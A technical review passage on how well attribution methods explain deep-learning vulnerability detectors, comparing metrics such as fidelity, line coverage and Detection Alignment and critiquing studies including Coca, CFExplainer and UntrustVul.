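A slice is a set of statements linked by dependences to a risky operation such as a memory copy, and the statements may come from several functions. Three of the seven detectors are therefore not function-level.

Cheng and colleagues ran five methods on the graph detectors (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GNN-LRP, Grad-CAM and DeepLift) and five on the sequence detectors (layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME, SHAP, gradient times input and a separate version of DeepLift). They count the two versions of DeepLift as different methods.

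LRP passes the detector's output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. GNN-LRP does the same for paths through a graph. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the detector's output for each, and fits a linear model whose weights become the token scores. PGExplainer trains a small network to predict an edge's importance from the vectors of the two nodes it joins, whereas GNNExplainer optimises a new mask for every function.

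The data came from BigVul, which the paper calls the Fan dataset, and from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a collection of mostly synthetic test programs. Cheng and colleagues used six types of vulnerability from SARD. Most detectors reached an F1 above 90% on SARD but did much worse on BigVul.

### Fidelity and line coverage

Cheng and colleagues measured fidelity as the average fall in the predicted probability when they masked the k nodes or tokens that a method scored highest, with k set to 1, 3, 5 or 7. If a detector's output for `set_name` falls from 0.93 to 0.25 without its top-ranked statement, the fidelity for that function is 0.68. For graphs, they also tried keeping only the top-ranked nodes, but randomly chosen nodes scored well on that test too, so the researchers relied mainly on masking.

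Line coverage is a form of recall:

```
coverage = |selected ∩ labelled| / |labelled|
```

They computed coverage for trigger lines, where the flaw takes effect, and for fix lines, which the repair changes. One SARD function stores text in a 50-byte array on lines 3 to 5, then copies 99 bytes out of it on line 9. The repair enlarges the array to 100 bytes by changing lines 3, 4 and 5, but leaves line 9, the trigger line, unchanged. A method that selects lines 3, 5 and 6 gets a fix-line coverage of 2/3 and a trigger-line coverage of 0.

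BigVul has no labels for trigger lines, so its results cover fix lines only. Those labels follow the dependence rule that IVDetect introduced.

Two rows serve as reference points for the scores. *Random* is the average score of randomly selected nodes or tokens over five draws. *Expectation*, despite its name, is the highest score possible for a given k. In the SARD example, a method that selects one statement can cover at most a third of the fix lines.

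### High fidelity with low coverage

On SARD, GNNExplainer's fidelity on IVDetect ranged from 74% to 92%, while its coverage ranged from 7% to 64% for trigger lines and from 18% to 66% for fix lines. Coverage probably varied so widely because the number of selected statements varied. In a later test on part of SARD, masking IVDetect's top-ranked statement lowered the predicted probability by 0.90 on average, but that statement was almost never a trigger line and covered 3% of them. Masking seven statements lowered the probability by 0.57, and those statements covered 68% of the trigger lines.

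Picking statements at random would give similar coverage on short functions. The SARD example has 12 statements, so one random statement covers a given line 8% of the time and seven cover it 58% of the time. GNNExplainer's coverage is close to this, at 7% with one statement and 64% with seven.

The same pair did no better on BigVul, where GNNExplainer covered 1 to 4 points more of the fix lines than Random, although its fidelity was far higher. On the Reveal and Devign detectors, all five graph methods covered fewer of BigVul's fix lines than a random choice.

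Grad-CAM had the best trigger-line coverage of the graph methods. It reached about 80% on DeepWuKong but did much worse on Reveal, and the other four graph methods were below Random in most cases. For fix lines in SARD, DeepLift had the best coverage on DeepWuKong, Reveal and Devign. GNN-LRP reached 82% on IVDetect but did much worse on the other three detectors. Good results on one detector therefore do not show that a method will work on another.

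The sequence methods show most clearly that fidelity and coverage are unrelated. These are the scores on SySeVR for the seven highest-scored tokens:

| Method | Fidelity, SARD | Fix-line coverage, SARD | Fidelity, BigVul | Fix-line coverage, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 21% | 0.22 | 3% |
| LRP | 0.69 | 18% | 0.12 | 2% |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 19% | 0.09 | 3% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 24% | 0.14 | 5% |
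| DeepLift | 0.42 | 25% | 0.09 | 4% |
| Random | 0.13 | 15% | 0.01 | 3% |
| Expectation | – | 86% | – | 28% |

LIME has the highest fidelity on both datasets, but on BigVul it covers no more fix lines than random tokens do. DeepLift has the lowest fidelity on SARD but the highest coverage. Among the sequence models on BigVul, SHAP on TokenLSTM does best, covering 9% of the tokens on fix lines, compared with 5% for random selection. The 9% is 30% of the attainable maximum.

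Two real vulnerabilities illustrate these averages. In the network tool curl, the fix for CVE-2018-16842 changes `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. In tcpdump, the fix for CVE-2017-12898 changes one bounds check. Reveal correctly flagged both functions, but none of the five graph methods selected the changed line in either function.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. That goes a little too far, because an accurate attribution of a detector that does not rely on the flaw would also have high fidelity and low coverage. Pintore and colleagues suggest using evaluations of this kind to choose the attribution method, so that a mismatch with the labels reflects the detector and not a poor explanation. That advice is hard to follow because no method performs best on every detector.

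### Retraining on matched pairs

To find out how much of the problem came from the detectors, Cheng and colleagues retrained them on pairs of vulnerable SARD functions and their repaired versions. They kept only pairs in which both versions had the same number of lines, so the two functions differed almost only in the fix lines. A detector trained on such pairs has fewer spurious features to use, so a good explanation method should rank the fix lines higher.

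They compared the original and retrained versions of Reveal, IVDetect and TokenLSTM on two vulnerability types, for which retraining had left detection accuracy about the same. These are the results on Reveal for the seven top-ranked nodes, before and after retraining:

| Method | Fix-line coverage | Trigger-line coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 57% → 56% | 56% → 54% | 0.31 → 0.14 |
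| PGExplainer | 65% → 50% | 73% → 17% | 0.42 → 0.11 |
| DeepLift | 73% → 80% | 75% → 41% | 0.74 → 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 40% → 68% | 61% → 40% | 0.45 → 0.21 |
| GNN-LRP | 73% → 80% | 64% → 62% | 0.53 → 0.28 |

After retraining, the three methods that use gradients or internal activations covered more fix lines, with Grad-CAM gaining 28 points. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which search for influential edges, did not improve. The changes on IVDetect were smaller and mixed, with Grad-CAM rising from 85% to 89% and DeepLift falling from 70% to 58%. On TokenLSTM, four of the five sequence methods improved, with SHAP improving most, from 21% to 34%.

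Trigger-line coverage fell because a trigger line is the same in both versions of a function and cannot help to tell them apart. This is a problem for localisation because a detector that learned perfectly from matched pairs would classify functions by the size of the array. Its attribution would then rank the overflowing copy low, although many reviewers would look for the copy first.

Cheng and colleagues also directly masked all the labelled fix lines and, separately, all the labelled trigger lines. Masking the fix lines lowered the probability more on every detector. For TokenLSTM, masking fix lines lowered it by 0.53 before retraining and 0.59 after, while masking trigger lines lowered it by 0.14 and 0.11. For Reveal, both drops were smaller after retraining, but the drop for fix lines went from about twice to about four times the drop for trigger lines.

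### Verdicts that change for the wrong reason

High fidelity tells us little if deleting almost anything can change the verdict. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the vulnerability-unrelated ratio (VUR). They took correctly flagged functions, masked 100 random sets of one to three nodes or tokens in each, and looked at the sets that changed the verdict to "safe":

```
VUR = (verdict changes from sets with no trigger or fix line) / (all verdict changes)
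```

In the SARD example, suppose 40 of the 100 sets change the verdict and 14 of those 40 include none of lines 3, 4, 5 and 9. The VUR is then 14/40 = 0.35. The other 60 sets have no effect on it.

On the full test sets, the VUR of the seven detectors ranged from 0.43 to 0.90. On the matched pairs, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.52 for the original and retrained models. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that unrelated changes easily mislead the detectors.

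The paper doesn't give the VUR expected by chance, which is needed to interpret the ratio. In the 12-statement example, a random pair of statements misses all four labelled lines 42% of the time, and the average for sets of one, two and three statements is 45%. A detector that reacted equally to every statement would therefore have a VUR of about 0.45 on this function, and a higher one on longer functions with the same number of labelled lines. Values near 0.5 would mean that the detector reacts no more strongly to the labelled lines than to other lines, which is bad for localisation but doesn't mean that it reacts more strongly to irrelevant code.

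"Unrelated" is also a loose description. Line 7 of the example fills the destination array and so determines how many bytes line 9 copies. Deleting line 7 could remove the overflow, but if the detector then changed its verdict, the change would count as a mistake.

A more convincing test used repairs that the detectors had not seen. SARD's repairs for each type of flaw tend to be alike, so Cheng and colleagues repaired a set of correctly flagged functions differently by hand, for example by limiting the copy to 50 bytes instead of enlarging the source array. The seven detectors classified only 10% to 32% of these versions correctly, 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on SARD's own repairs. The detectors seem to have learned to recognize SARD's repairs.

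One of the printed repairs shrinks the destination array to 50 bytes but appears to leave a later line that writes to position 99, which would be a new out-of-bounds write. If other manual repairs had similar faults, some of the "vulnerable" verdicts counted as errors were right.

Variable names also affected DeepWuKong, even though it replaces them with symbols such as `VAR1`. When Cheng and colleagues changed the order of the symbols in one pair of functions, the detector misclassified both. They tested no detector built on a pre-trained transformer such as CodeBERT, so the results may not apply to LineVul.

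### Coca: train the detector first, then explain it

Renaming a variable should never change a detector's verdict. Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Coca* that explaining a detector that reacts to such edits only reveals its spurious features, so they make the detector less sensitive to these edits before explaining it.

Their training uses six kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour unchanged:

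- renaming functions or variables
- swapping the two sides of a logical operation
- swapping neighbouring statements that do not depend on each other
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse
- swapping the two branches of an `if` and negating its condition
- replacing a `switch` with `if` statements

Each function receives about three of them on average. Contrastive training adjusts the graph network so that a function and its edited copy get similar vectors, while different functions get different ones. A second loss term pulls together the vectors of functions with the same label. Finally, Cao and colleagues freeze the network and train a classifier on its vectors.

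Cao and colleagues tested this on 335,671 functions merged from five datasets. F1 rose from 32.0% to 35.9% for Devign, from 34.6% to 38.1% for Reveal and from 27.2% to 32.3% for DeepWuKong. Without the term that uses labels, leaving only the term for edited copies, Reveal's F1 fell to 29.0%, lower than with ordinary training. They do not report how often the six edits changed a verdict before and after the training, so the higher F1 is only indirect evidence that the detectors became more robust.

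Coca's explainer looks for a part of the graph that is both sufficient and necessary for the verdict. GNNExplainer only asks for a part that is sufficient, which can leave harmless statements in the explanation. Coca minimises

```
size of the selected part + α · L_factual + (1 − α) · L_counterfactual
```

The factual loss is zero if the detector, given only the selected part of the graph, scores "vulnerable" at least 0.5 higher than "safe". The counterfactual loss is zero if the detector, given only the rest of the graph, scores "safe" at least 0.5 higher than "vulnerable". Suppose the selected part is the two edges into the `memcpy` line of `set_name`. If the detector outputs 0.90 for these edges alone, the margin is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the factual loss is zero. If it outputs 0.40 for the rest of the graph, the margin for "safe" is only 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the counterfactual loss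 is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The search would then look for another edge to add.

Cao and colleagues compared explainers on 10,000 correctly flagged functions from a dataset called D2A, using the statements on the path that triggers the flaw as labels. These are the averages for the retrained Reveal:

| Explainer | Looks for | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Sufficient part | 23.1% | 47.3% | 17.1% |
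| PGExplainer | Sufficient part | 26.8% | 51.3% | 21.4% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Necessary part | 39.1% | 34.7% | 28.7% |
| Coca | Both | 49.5% | 58.4% | 45.0% |

Overlap is the number of statements that the explanation and the labels share, divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods that look for a sufficient part find more of the labelled statements than the one that looks for a necessary part, but they also include more harmless ones. Coca finds more labelled statements and includes fewer harmless ones than any of the three.

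Training also contributed. With the ordinary Reveal model, Coca's explainer had a precision of 35.6% and an overlap of 34.4%. Other explainers also did better with the retrained models.

The main reason for caution is that the labels may be inaccurate. Cao and colleagues chose D2A because it annotates the path to the flaw, which they consider more reliable than labels inferred from patches. Cheng and colleagues rejected D2A because a static analyser produced its labels and Croft and colleagues had found more than two thirds of them inaccurate. Cao and colleagues had two security experts check labels, which should reduce the problem. They also asked five people to judge explanations of ten functions each, and in 86% of the answers the participants agreed that the explanation contained enough information. The participants saw the correct annotations next to Coca's output and saw no other explainer's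 output, so their answers don't show that Coca is better than the alternatives.

### CFExplainer: the smallest change that reverses the verdict

CFExplainer, which Chu, Wan and colleagues present in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, looks only for the necessary part. They reason that a developer wants to know what would have to change for the detector to classify the code as safe.

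Like GNNExplainer, it scales the edges of the PDG by a learned mask, but it rewards the opposite outcome:

```
L = α · P("vulnerable" | scaled edges) + (1 − α) · distance(scaled edges, original edges)
```

The first term falls as the verdict moves towards "safe", and the second is smaller the closer the graph stays to the original. After 800 optimisation steps per function, CFExplainer takes the eight edges with the lowest mask values as its explanation. It can then try all combinations of these edges (at most 255) and list those whose removal reverses the verdict.

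In `set_name`, suppose removing the edge from line 1 to line 3 lowers the output from 0.93 to 0.45, while removing the edge from line 2 to line 3 lowers it only to 0.85. The smallest change that reverses the prediction is then removing the first edge, which carries `len` and `src` into the copy. This edge locates the flaw better than GNNExplainer's explanation of lines 1, 2 and 3 in the earlier example.

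However, a programmer can't make this change, because the copy needs a length and a source. The real fix adds an `if` statement with new edges, but CFExplainer can only remove edges. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers methods that can also add edges, for graphs in general. It found no method that was consistently best on measures such as explanation size and running time.

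Chu and colleagues tested CFExplainer on BigVul with four graph networks, counting an explanation as correct if it included at least one deleted or modified statement:

| Graph network | Correct, GNNExplainer | Correct, CFExplainer | Statement F1, GNNExplainer | Statement F1, CFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.1% | 61.2% | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| GGNN | 61.3% | 61.3% | 18.8% | 18.5% |
| GIN | 53.4% | 60.1% | 15.1% | 18.0% |
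| GraphConv | 53.1% | 53.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

The paper reports average gains of 12% to 28% in correct explanations, but these are relative to the average of six baselines, some of them weak. The gain over GNNExplainer is clear only on GIN. The paper includes no random baseline, and its rates of correct explanations may be close to chance. Eight edges can connect up to 16 statements, and in the earlier 40-line example, ten random lines would succeed 59% of the time.

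CFExplainer had a larger lead on the probability of necessity, the share of explanations whose removal reverses the verdict. It beat every baseline on all four networks, whatever the number of edges. Because CFExplainer optimises this quantity, the result confirms that the optimisation works but does not show whether the removed edges belong to the flaw.

The method depends heavily on the detector. Chu and colleagues warn that a detector that has learned biased patterns may misclassify the altered graph, and their four detectors had F1 scores of only 51% to 56%. If a detector's prediction changes after unrelated deletions as often as Cheng and colleagues found, the smallest change that reverses the prediction will often be unrelated to the vulnerability. Coca's order of training the detector first and explaining its predictions afterwards therefore makes more sense.

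### Training on pairs that a language model wrote

Matched pairs can also serve as training data for real code. In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) took functions from PrimeVul in the improper input validation category and asked GPT-4o-mini to make a small change to each, turning safe functions vulnerable and vulnerable ones safe. This gave 27,556 functions, half of them vulnerable. They trained a detector based on Devign on these functions and explained it with Illuminati, a method that selects influential parts of a graph.

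Overall accuracy rose from 51.8% to 97.8%, and pairwise accuracy from 4.5% to 95.8%. However, the detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's edits instead of vulnerabilities, because GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions but only 429 of the safe ones. A detector that recognised only those edits would be right 96.9% of the time if the test data had the same proportions. In the published example, the edited function contains a comment announcing the introduced vulnerability. Accuracy on the worst group of functions also rose, from 0.7% to 85.5%, which would rule out this explanation if the groups separate original functions from edited ones.

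### Warning about verdicts with irrelevant lines

A tool could warn the reviewer when the detector's verdict and explanation don't fit the code, instead of improving either one. *UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) looks for correct verdicts that come with irrelevant highlighted lines. In one example, LineVul flags a function with almost 100% confidence. The vulnerable line, which opens a file unsafely, gets 8% of the total attention score, less than the function signature (13%) and a line in another branch (27%).

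UntrustVul compares each highlighted line with lines that were vulnerable in past data. It also follows control and data dependences to see whether the highlighted line leads to a line that resembles those vulnerable ones. A line that fails both checks counts as irrelevant. In `set_name`, line 2 resembles no known flaw, but it passes because it defines `dst` for the `memcpy` line. The line `return 0;` would fail both checks.

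A detector's confidence cannot replace these checks. Across four detectors on BigVul, the rank correlation between confidence and how much the highlighted lines overlapped the labelled ones was 0.11 for one detector and between −0.19 and −0.14 for the other three.

Tung and colleagues tested UntrustVul on about 115,000 verdicts from the detectors LineVul, IVDetect, Reveal and SVulD. It detected untrustworthy verdicts with an F1 of 82% to 94% and an AUC of 70% to 88%. The AUC is the better guide because most of the verdicts were untrustworthy. If 80% of verdicts were untrustworthy, a tool that flagged every verdict would have an F1 of 89%.

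## Detection Alignment: comparing the lines a model uses with the labelled lines

UntrustVul checks one verdict at a time. Pintore and colleagues instead proposed Detection Alignment (DA), a single score for how far a detector's verdicts rely on the vulnerable lines. On a scale from 0 to 1, none of the nine detectors they tested scored above 0.14, and they conclude that most correct verdicts are based on non-vulnerable lines. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on how a good ranking of lines and a useless one would score.

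### The formula

Like LineVul's ranking, DA starts by scoring each token with an attribution method and summing the scores over each line. Pintore and colleagues then rescale the line totals to between 0 and 1 and compare them with the labels, which are 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other.

The comparison uses the Jaccard index, the overlap measure from Coca's evaluation. Unlike line coverage, it falls with every unnecessary line. Because relevance comes in degrees, Pintore and colleagues use the version for fuzzy sets, where a line can belong to a set to a degree of, say, 0.3:

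```
DA = Σ_l min(r_l, g_l) / Σ_l max(r_l, g_l)
```

Here r_l is the rescaled relevance of line l and g_l is its label. The table applies the formula to `set_name`, with the invented attention totals from the LineVul section divided by the largest of them:

| Line | Relevance | Label | Smaller of the two | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `int set_name(...) {` | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 `char *dst = u->name;` | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
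| 3 `memcpy(dst, src, len);` | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 4 `u->name_len = len;` | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 5 `return 0;` | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 6 `}` | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | | 0.86 | 2.97 |

The alignment is 0.86 / 2.97 = 0.29. Because every label is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the total relevance on the labelled lines divided by the sum of the number of labelled lines and the total relevance on the other lines.

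A detector's DA is the average over the vulnerable functions in the test set. If the detector calls a vulnerable function safe, that function counts as 0.

### Three models and three training sets

Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers. Two of them, LineVul and a plain CodeBERT classifier, use the same 12-layer CodeBERT network. The third, CodeT5-small, has six encoder layers, which read the code, and six decoder layers, which produce the output. The researchers trained each model for up to 10 epochs with the same learning rate and 512-token limit, and kept the version with the best F1 on validation data.

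Each model was trained three times, once each on BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul. Devign, which shares its name with a detector, has 27,318 C functions, 45.6% of them vulnerable. Its creators selected security-related commits by keyword and had people check them, but Pintore and colleagues cite a later audit that found only 24% of the "vulnerable" labels correct. PrimeVul merges the security commits of several earlier datasets, including BigVul but not Devign, and 3% of its 235,768 functions are vulnerable.

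All nine detectors were tested on the same BigVul data because the metric needs line labels. PrimeVul's training data may therefore contain functions from the test set, and Pintore and colleagues do not mention removing any.

They computed relevance using first-layer attention, last-layer attention, layer integrated gradients, and a newer method called AttnLRP.

### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers. *Beyond Fidelity* tested LRP on recurrent networks. Dividing relevance among the inputs of a linear layer is simple because the output is a sum with one term from each input. Attention is harder because it multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input.

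Suppose one attention head computes its output for `len` from two tokens, with a weight of 0.6 on `memcpy` and 0.4 on `len` itself, and that their values are 3 and 0.5. The output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2. If the later layers assign this output a relevance of 1, `memcpy` accounts for 1.8 / 2 = 0.9 of it and `len` for 0.1. AttnLRP gives half of each share to the value and half to the weight:

| Token | Weight | Value | Share of the output | Relevance of the value | Relevance of the weight |
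|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `memcpy` | 0.6 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| `len` | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weights come from raw scores, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. AttnLRP replaces softmax with a linear approximation at the current input, which gives this rule:

```
R(score_i) = score_i · (R(weight_i) − weight_i · Σ_k R(weight_k))
```

With raw scores of 1.4 and 1.0, the score for `memcpy` receives a relevance of 1.4 × (0.45 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.21, and the one for `len` receives 1.0 × (0.05 − 0.4 × 0.5) = −0.15. Together, the scores receive only 0.06 of the 0.5 assigned to the weights. The rest goes to the constant term of the approximation, which belongs to no token. The method then splits each score's relevance equally between the query and the key that produced it, and continues to the layer below.

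AttnLRP takes a single backward pass, and its scores depend on the detector's prediction, unlike first-layer attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues point out that attention weights explain only the attention step and leave out the feed-forward layers, where language models store much of their factual knowledge. In their tests on language and vision transformers, AttnLRP was more faithful to the models than integrated gradients, which gave noisy scores on large transformers.

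However, equal splitting can give different relevances in networks that compute the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. You, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, whose architecture CodeBERT follows, to classify film reviews, and compared the relevance scores with the effect of deleting each word. An older LRP variant that treats the attention weights as constants matched these effects better than AttnLRP did. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing LRP methods lose part of the relevance because they ignore the encoding of each token's position. AttnLRP is therefore a useful second check on which lines a detector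 like LineVul used, but its results aren't conclusive.

### Low alignment everywhere

The table gives F1 for whole functions and DA for each relevance score. Pintore and colleagues left out LineVul trained on PrimeVul because its F1 was below 0.01.

| Training set | Model | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
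| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 0.0062 |

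LineVul trained on BigVul has an F1 of 0.91 and an alignment between 0.085 and 0.121. Detectors trained on the other two datasets reach an F1 of at most 0.29 on BigVul, so what they learned does not transfer to it. Yet one of the worst detectors has the highest alignment in the table, 0.138.

That detector and its two neighbours, all trained on Devign, do about as well as flagging every function would. *Outside the Comfort Zone* (2024) reports that a CodeBERT model without fine-tuning called every function in LineVul's BigVul data vulnerable, with an F1 of 0.106. The Devign-trained models probably also flag most functions, because nearly half of their training data is vulnerable. If so, they miss few vulnerable functions and get few alignment scores of zero, which raises their overall alignment.

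Pintore and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.61 between F1 and alignment, which is not statistically significant. Across the eight rows above, the correlation is −0.31 for first-layer attention, −0.55 for AttnLRP, −0.45 for integrated gradients and +0.45 for last-layer attention. With so few models, there is no clear relationship in either direction.

First-layer attention agrees with the labels better than last-layer attention in seven of the eight rows. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the first layers capture more meaningful patterns. Line length may be a simpler explanation, since evenly spread attention alone gives `set_name` an alignment of 0.16. If labelled lines tend to be long, first-layer attention could align better just because it follows line length more closely. On the two best detectors, attention from either layer aligns better with the labels than AttnLRP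 and integrated gradients do, even though those two methods take the whole network into account.

### The strcpy and memcpy case

Pintore and colleagues work through a function from BigVul called `path_name`, which the Devign-trained CodeBERT correctly flags. The labelled line is line 14, where `strcpy` copies a string and may write past the end of the memory reserved for it. Its first-layer attention gives it a relevance of 0.354. The other lines have a combined relevance of 7.39, most of it on lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19, and line 18 calls `memcpy`. The alignment is

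```
0.354 / (1 + 7.39) = 0.354 / 8.39 = 0.042
```

The training data may explain this. Of the 10,018 vulnerable Devign functions that Pintore and colleagues counted, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`, so the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities.

This argument omits the counts for safe functions. If 7.6% of safe functions also contain `memcpy`, its presence does not help the model predict the label. First-layer attention is also weak evidence of why the model reached its verdict, and it would favour line 1, the function's long signature, anyway.

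Raising the relevance of line 14 from 0.354 to the maximum of 1, with the other lines unchanged, would give only 1 / 8.39 = 0.12, about the average of the better rows in the table.

In a second example, the same model misses a flaw in `arm_dma_alloc`, a memory function for ARM processors. BigVul labels line 4, but the relevance is concentrated on line 8. The alignment is 0 because the model classified the function as safe, and it would be 0 for any distribution of relevance.

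### What a perfect ranking scores

Here are four sets of relevance scores, after rescaling, for a function of 20 lines with one labelled line:

| Relevance of the labelled line | Relevance of the other 19 lines | Rank of the labelled line | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 for one line, 0 for the rest | 2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.3 each | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 each | tied | 0.05 |

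In the third row, the labelled line comes first by a wide margin, so a reviewer would find the flaw immediately, but the alignment is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.15. The second row has a worse ranking but three times the alignment. DA is high when relevance is concentrated on the labelled lines, so it helps show what a verdict rests on but is a poor measure of whether the ranking is useful. LineVul's ranking is therefore compatible with its low alignment.

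The alignment also depends on how the scores are rescaled, and Pintore and colleagues do not give the formula. Dividing by the largest score leaves raw scores of 1 and 0.3 unchanged and gives an alignment of 0.15. Rescaling the same scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 gives an alignment of 1.

The last row gives the alignment expected when relevance carries no information, which equals the share of lines that are labelled. This share is 7% in BigVul's median vulnerable function, but the average must be higher because a quarter of the functions have at least 20%. The quartiles put the average between 7% and 32%. LineVul missed about 12% of the vulnerable functions when Al Debeyan and colleagues retrained it, which lowers the range to between 6% and 28%. Its alignments of 0.085 to 0.121 fall inside this range, so a detector that gave every line equal relevance might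 do as well. Without the exact baseline, we cannot tell whether LineVul's relevance favours the labelled lines at all.

Several things push the values down whatever the detector uses:

- The zeros for missed functions mix recall into the score. An alignment of 0.10 could mean 0.10 on every function, or 0.40 on a quarter of them and nothing on the rest.
- The token limit cuts off about two in five of the vulnerable test functions. If two of a function's four labelled lines lie beyond the cut, its alignment cannot exceed 0.5, unless the calculation leaves those lines out.
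- A function without any labelled line, such as one whose patch only added code, scores 0 for every possible distribution of relevance, unless Pintore and colleagues excluded it.

But missed functions alone cannot explain the PrimeVul rows. An F1 of 0.17 requires a recall of at least 9%, so CodeBERT must have flagged at least about 95 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions. An average alignment of 0.00004 over all 1,055 gives a total of about 0.05, barely more than `path_name` reached by itself. Giving every line equal relevance would produce a far higher total. Either almost none of the flagged functions had a labelled line in the part the model reads, or something went wrong in the calculation.

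The low alignment values show that all four attribution methods spread relevance over many lines that BigVul does not label. The detectors may still have used the flaws, because some of those lines may give useful context and many of BigVul's labels are wrong. The detectors' failure to transfer between datasets is better evidence that they rely on spurious features than the low alignment is.

### Same network, F1 of 0.40 and 0.91

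Pintore and colleagues use the same network, data and training settings for CodeBERT and LineVul, yet CodeBERT reaches an F1 of 0.40 on BigVul and LineVul reaches 0.91. They do not discuss this difference.

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) came close to reproducing the 0.40 in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, where CodeBERT scored 0.36 to 0.38 after training on LineVul's own split of BigVul. Two related models, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, scored about the same. *VulStyle* (2026) reports a much smaller gap between LineVul and CodeBERT, with LineVul only 7 points ahead on BigVul.

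So the architecture can't be the cause, and results from the other training sets support this. The two models score the same when trained on Devign, but when trained on PrimeVul, LineVul fails completely while CodeBERT reaches 0.17. Something in LineVul's set-up seems to suit BigVul in particular.

Input formatting is a plausible cause. LineVul keeps newline characters, while some training scripts replace every run of spaces and newlines with a single space. If the vulnerable and safe functions in BigVul differ in their spacing, only a model that receives the spacing can use the difference. Some researchers routinely remove it. For example, *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) deletes blank lines, comments and the spaces at both ends of each line in BigVul before any test. Comments are an unlikely cause, since LineVul's F1 rose when Al Debeyan and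 colleagues removed them along with other faulty data.

No published study seems to have isolated the cause. A direct test would be to train both pipelines on the raw text, then on text with all whitespace normalised. If LineVul's score fell to about 0.40 on the normalised text, most of its advantage would come from formatting.

Cleaner labels also remove much of the advantage. *VulValidate* (2026) corrected or dropped doubtful labels in a merged benchmark and retrained five detectors. LineVul found 17% of the vulnerable functions and had an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.42 for CodeT5.

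### Names, calls and other spurious features in BigVul

Rahman and colleagues looked for spurious features without using attributions or line labels. They edited the test functions without changing the program's behaviour, then measured how far F1 fell.

For variable names, they listed the names that occur often in vulnerable training functions but never in safe ones, and the reverse. They then renamed the variables in each test function with names from the opposite class. For calls to library functions, they inserted five blocks of five calls typical of the opposite class, each block behind a condition that is never true. Each change had a control with random names or random calls. These are the F1 scores on BigVul:

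| Change to the test functions | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random variable names | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Five most frequent names of the opposite class | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Random calls that never run | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Calls of the opposite class that never run | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Names and calls of the opposite class | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

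In the controls, adding random calls lengthens the function just as much but barely changes F1, so the detectors' predictions depend on which functions the code calls. That calls which can never run change a detector's prediction supports the idea behind the `memcpy` explanation much better than the counts do. Renaming three variables in a Devign function that leaks memory also lowered CodeBERT's output from 0.95 to 0.23.

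The test uses the most misleading names available, so it shows how sensitive the detectors are to names, but not how many of their ordinary predictions depend on them. All three detectors also start from an F1 below 0.40. LineVul, whose high score needs explaining, was not tested.

Rahman and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by averaging each prediction over 40 randomly chosen training functions, whose names and calls should cancel out. CodeBERT's F1 on BigVul rose from 0.38 to 0.41. On the functions with both changes, it rose only from 0.06 to 0.07, so the averaging removed little of the dependence.

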